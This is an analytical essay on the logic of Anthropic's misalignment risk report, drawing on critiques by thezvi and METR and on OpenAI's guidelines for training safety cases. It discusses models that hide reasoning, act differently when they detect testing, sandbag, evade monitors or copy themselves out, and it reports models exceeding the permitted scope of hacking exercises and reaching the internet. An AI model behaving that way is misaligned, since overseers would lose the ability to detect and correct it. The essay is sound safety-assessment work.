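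The boundary between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is less clear. A model that misbehaves whenever it is confident that nobody is testing it would misbehave on most of the inputs it receives in use, but tests would not reveal this. The sum is still valid if Anthropic counts this model as context-dependent. But then one of the most worrying cases falls under Claim 4, which Anthropic holds with less confidence than its claim about pervasive misalignment.

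The product in step 3 is exact only if the last factor is a share of harm, not of incidents. Suppose a company stops nine incidents that would each have caused one unit of harm, but misses a tenth that causes 100 units. It has stopped 90% of the incidents but only about 8% of the harm. To use Anthropic's conclusion that harm is "likely to be mitigated" in the product, a reader has to add the premise that Anthropic stops large harms about as reliably as small ones.

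The table shows the value Anthropic gives each factor.

| Misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm (Claim 4) | Combined with probability | Low (Claim 5) |

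Nobody can do the multiplication, because the factors are words. "Very low" might mean 1% to one reader and 0.01% to another, and the difference matters when the harm could be catastrophic. The missing estimate is less of a problem, because a cautious reader can assume the worst possible harm in that row.

The argument's structure supports one firm deduction. Claim 8 rates engineered risk only as "low", and a sum of harms is at least as large as each of its parts. As thezvi points out, the overall rating therefore could not have been better than "low", even if Anthropic had ruled out every other danger.

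The definition of misalignment also limits what the conclusion covers. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. Honest mistakes do not count. The February edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), had included models that distort safety research "inadvertently" and "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. In the August version, even R(uncovered) excludes harm from such mistakes, so none of the eight claims limits it. thezvi considers this a serious omission and gives the example of a series of failures at OpenAI that led up to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In thezvi's account, most of the harm was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process.

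### Harm outside the eight pathways

Anthropic needs Claim 7, that its "threat modeling is sufficient", to get from covered risk to total risk. The main support is that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways. This is an argument from absence, which relies on the premise that Anthropic would have thought of any other important pathway. It shows which hazards the analysts considered but not how complete their list is.

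In February, Anthropic dealt with "other pathways" under a heading at the end of its overall assessment. The August report makes the completeness of the list a numbered claim. Deductivists promise this kind of improvement, because a reader can see that the conclusion fails without the claim. thezvi rejects Claim 7, partly because Anthropic tends to argue that the clearest form of a danger is unlikely and then treat the whole danger as unlikely. Anthropic also planned its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so good defences against those pathways are weak evidence about a pathway nobody foresaw.

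Anthropic could test Claim 7 by asking several outside groups to list pathways without seeing its list. If they kept finding the same eight, the claim would be stronger, though they might all overlook the same pathway.

Claim 8, about engineered misalignment, rests on the generalisations that a capable backdoor is hard to insert without detection and that people who could insert one are unlikely to want a catastrophe, which would harm them too. The second may be true of most people with access to a model's training, but it has to be true of the few who would try to insert a backdoor. Someone who wanted a model to secretly obey them might cause a catastrophe without wanting one.

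### Claim 1: covert capabilities

Claim 1 is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". By covert capabilities, Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. Its evidence is that the models perform poorly in tests of four skills: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of the written reasoning, disguising actions, and choosing when to misbehave.

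These results come from a sample of tests, so the inference is partly statistical. It is also an argument from absence, because Anthropic looked for an ability and did not find it. Anthropic says what the ability would consist of, but leaves open whether a model with the ability would show it.

The tests have the same problem as an audit that the model might recognise. They are good at ruling out capable models that cooperate but poor at ruling out those that hide the ability, which matter most.

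Anthropic can reasonably reply that abilities usually grow gradually, so an earlier model would have shown partial skill before any model could hide it completely. But Anthropic concedes, among the report's limitations, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Checking the tests against models known to have the skill would help only partly, because those are the models in which someone managed to detect it.

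The written reasoning may also reveal less than it seems to. According to thezvi, a later part of the report discloses that grading during training put "quite a lot" of pressure on this reasoning. If that pressure taught the models to leave out suspicious reasoning, it would undercut the inference from innocent reasoning to innocent intentions, even though every transcript would still be genuine.

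Most of the other claims use Claim 1 as a premise. Anthropic usually argues that it has seen no sign of some kind of misalignment, that the models could not have hidden it, and that such misalignment is therefore unlikely to exist. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 7 hardly depends on Claim 1, and neither does one part of the support for Claim 4, which is that current models lack the skill to complete a catastrophic plan.

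### Four lines of support for Claim 3

Claim 3 is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic offers four lines of support for it, 3.1 to 3.4.

| Line of support | Kind of inference | What Anthropic answers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1: Earlier models showed no such misalignment | Analogy, resting on an argument from absence | Are the models alike? Their training was similar | Does greater capability make the new models different? |
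| 3.2: Models deliberately trained to misbehave did so obviously | Analogy with research models | What happened in the experiments? The misbehaviour was easy to see | Could ordinary training produce something subtler? |
| 3.3: The training of these models probably did not cause it | Absence of signs in training | Where would signs appear? In training, before release | Would a model that recognised training show them? |
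| 3.4: The alignment assessment found none | Absence of signs in tests | How good was the search? Anthropic stress-tested it | How much worse would it work on a misaligned model? |

thezvi finds parts of this, especially 3.2 and 3.3, hard for an outsider to evaluate. A reader who accepts them anyway is making an argument from authority, with Anthropic as the expert. Claude's own review of the assessment does little to help, since its honesty is part of what is in question.

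After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic said it was less confident in line 3.2. For line 3.4, Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the assessment. thezvi replies that awareness would undermine it much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. The objection is right to focus on that case, because well-behaved models acting the same in tests and in use is no evidence that a misaligned one would. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

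Anthropic rates 3.1 and 3.4 as showing that the misalignment is "unlikely", and 3.2 and 3.3 as showing only that it is "somewhat unlikely". It combines the four to conclude that the misalignment is "very unlikely". This is legitimate if the four lines of evidence can fail separately, but 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 depend heavily on Claim 1, and 3.2 depends on it in part. They may therefore all be wrong together, as with the four lines of evidence about refusals that shared one assumption.

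Suppose that "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each line by itself would reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to the corresponding level.

1. The odds after a single line are 1 to 9 for "unlikely" and 3 to 7 for "somewhat unlikely".
2. If the lines are independent, the odds multiply: 1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 is about 0.0023, so the probability of misalignment falls to about 0.2%.
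3. Now suppose that 5% of misaligned models could hide well enough to make all four lines look reassuring. The combined odds cannot fall below 0.05 to 1, so the probability stays at about 5%.

More lines of support of the same kind would not lower that last figure, so the most useful way to strengthen Claim 3 may be to work on Claim 1 or to add support that does not rely on the model's visible behaviour.

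### Known misalignment and the chance of stopping it

Claim 2 concerns misbehaviour that Anthropic has already seen. Anthropic argues that this behaviour is concerning but not catastrophic, that the models were mostly trying too hard to complete a task, and that there is no sign of covert misalignment. This argument generalises from recorded cases to future ones. Anthropic addresses the causes of the recorded behaviour but leaves open whether the record is complete. It warns that it is inherently hard to detect when a model deliberately underperforms, and that it had not yet reviewed transcripts from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute.

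In October, Anthropic published its review of those transcripts, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. This rate of about 21% applies to one kind of exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The finding shows that the sample behind Claim 2 lacked an important group of cases when Anthropic drew its conclusion, but not that known misalignment will cause a catastrophe.

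Anthropic's argument for Claim 4, about context-dependent misalignment, is largely the same as its argument for Claim 3, but Anthropic is less confident in it because testers have fewer chances to notice misalignment that appears only under narrow conditions. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. This separate reason does not require Anthropic to know the model's aims, but it will weaken as models become more capable.

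Claim 5 is that Anthropic would probably prevent harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harms inside the company, the argument is a chain:

1. A model that tried to do harm would probably try many times.
2. If so, many of the attempts would probably happen where Anthropic monitors.
3. If so, Anthropic would probably detect at least one.
4. If so, Anthropic would probably manage to prevent the harm.

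Each link takes the previous one as given, so their probabilities multiply. If "probably" means 80%, the probability that all four links hold is only about 41%. For the conclusion to reach 80%, each link needs a probability of nearly 95%. Readers can easily miss this drop because every step uses the same reassuring word.

Repeated attempts make detection more likely, as long as detection is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, each with a 50% chance of happening where Anthropic monitors, and the monitors independently catch a tenth of the attempts they cover. The chance that every attempt escapes detection is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can evade the monitors every time, the chance that every attempt escapes is at least 10%, however many attempts it makes. Link 3 therefore depends on Claim 1 too.

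thezvi adds another doubt about link 3, which is that reviewers may see an attempt at serious harm and take it for the ordinary misbehaviour they already tolerate. There is a doubt about link 2 as well. By thezvi's account, Anthropic discloses elsewhere in the report that some agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

Anthropic handles the remaining cases separately. It argues that a model holding back effort is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and might be caught. It also argues that it would probably stop irreversible harms, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, before they did catastrophic damage. It regards outside customers' use of the models as less dangerous than its own staff's, because customers use them less and more conservatively. These arguments are mostly generalisations from present practice, so the critical question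 is whether that practice will last.

Claim 6 is more modest: Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees because such misalignment, if it exists, has already gone undetected. This objection concerns conditional probability and can make a large difference. The following figures are again illustrative.

| | Claim 1 true | Claim 1 false |
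|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of unknown pervasive misalignment | 0.5% | 10% |
| Share of harm not prevented | 10% | 80% |

The overall chance of the misalignment is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1.45%, and the average share of harm not prevented is 17%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.25%, which is too low because Claim 1 is probably false if the misalignment exists, and prevention works badly when Claim 1 is false. Multiplying within each column and adding the results gives the correct figure of about 0.85%, more than three times as high. Anthropic's formula is valid only if its last factor is estimated on the assumption that the misalignment exists.

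### Why the rating rose

In February, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low but not negligible". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company said it changed the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic believes its claims support "very low" for covered risk but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased.

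The incidents were a problem because nobody noticed them until a later search, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a case that this search had missed. They did not rebut the overall conclusion, because none of them was a catastrophe. They also did not show that the models have strong covert capabilities, because the models acted in transcripts that anyone at Anthropic could have read.

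Claim 1 implies that misbehaviour would leave visible signs, but not that anybody would look at them. The incidents therefore undermined the unstated premise that Anthropic would have noticed such signs. In an argument without that premise, the same facts would undercut the inference from seeing no misbehaviour to there being none.

They also undermined a premise about containment, since the models had reached the internet from exercises that were supposed to be closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute supports the part of this diagnosis that concerns the models, because the testers there had given the model internet access on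 purpose, so better containment would not have corrected its behaviour.

Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so it could fairly treat the incidents as new examples of known misalignment. The incidents still count against Claim 2, because that claim depends on how much harm known misalignment does.

A deductivist would object that Anthropic lowered its confidence in the conclusion without lowering its confidence in any particular premise. If the incidents made Anthropic less certain, some premise must have become less probable, and readers should know which. Anthropic can reply that a surprise is also evidence of undiscovered mistakes, and that an allowance for these does not belong to any single premise. The reply has some merit, but much of the doubt clearly could have been assigned to the premise that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour.

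### METR's October review

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of the misalignment section. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

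These objections attack the argument in different places:

| METR's objection | What it attacks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence cannot confidently rule out misalignment | The inference from the four lines of support to Claim 3 | The evidence may be accurate, but "very unlikely" is too strong |
| The methods might not detect a higher risk | The unstated premise that a higher risk would have shown | A reassuring result becomes weak evidence |
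| Monitoring is weaker than it appears | A premise of Claim 5, and of the arguments from absence | Anthropic would detect and prevent less than it claims |

The most general doubt is whether Anthropic would have detected a higher risk. If it would have reached the verdict "low" in much the same way had the risk been high, the verdict is little evidence that the risk is low, however honestly Anthropic reached it. The measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss would then be close to zero.

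None of the three objections rebuts the conclusion. METR replaced Anthropic's main argument with the shorter argument that a model that is not capable enough will not cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. METR had reasoned similarly in its review of the 2025 pilot report. It thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In May, METR (2026) rejected Anthropic's evidence for its conclusion about automated research but accepted the conclusion, again partly because of what the model could not do.

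Limited capability is a good reason to think a model poses low risk, and reviewers can measure it more easily than a model's aims. But it cannot support the same conclusion about much more capable models. If the other arguments have not improved by the time those models exist, the case for low risk will lose its main support, even if no one has found new signs of misalignment. Reviewers who rely on limited capability also have to answer the critical question about hiding, since a model might underperform in tests on purpose.

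A more deductive layout would probably have helped a little to expose METR's doubt about Claim 3 sooner. Anthropic had already written out several of the necessary premises, for example that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the assessment and that training had not simply taught the models to pass it. In August, thezvi attacked both. But the layout had no premise stating that the four lines could fail independently. Without that premise, "very unlikely" does not follow from "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and a reviewer checking for validity should have stopped at that step.

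The doubt about detection supports the deductivists more clearly. They would have required a side claim such as "if the risk were higher, these methods would have shown it". That claim needs its own evidence, such as trials in which Anthropic plants serious misbehaviour and measures how much of it the whole process finds. Asking Walton's question about how thorough the search was would have shown the same need for evidence.

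No layout would have exposed the weakness in monitoring to the public, because the relevant examples were in the confidential version. Outsiders could have identified the claim to question if the report had included the line "our monitoring catches most serious misbehaviour", but they would still have needed METR to learn that there was good reason to doubt it.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

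OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and has not yet claimed to have a full one. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

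A safety case written before or during training improves on the timing of a risk report because it could change how a developer makes the model. Anthropic's August report assessed models that its staff were already using. Feakins and colleagues had criticised AI safety cases for neglecting the period before and during training.

The guidelines are mostly about procedure, and 卜 describes the main ones in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation should cover the training itself, the containment of the model and live monitoring. Someone who didn't write it then looks for weaknesses in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered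 for too long, training pauses automatically. A discovery that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every run it affects.

This is a procedure for defeasible argument. The dissent report is a search for defeaters, and the plan to pause allows for new information to overturn the conclusion. Anthropic's decomposition shows which claims the conclusion needs, but when the summer's incidents weakened one of them, the rating changed by one word. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a comparable discovery during training should stop the run, even if nobody can say how much it changes the risk.

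The procedure still depends on what people notice. OpenAI wants monitors that reliably catch known types of misalignment, but that goal doesn't cover the unknown types, which Anthropic tries to address in Claims 3 and 4. The team's reply to a dissent report may also be poor, and the people who judge it work for the company. OpenAI plans to open the safety documentation to internal oversight bodies, give auditors enough access to check it, and publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. Outsiders could attack Claim 7 within days because Anthropic had published it, but they could do the same to the premises of an OpenAI safety case only if OpenAI published the case too.
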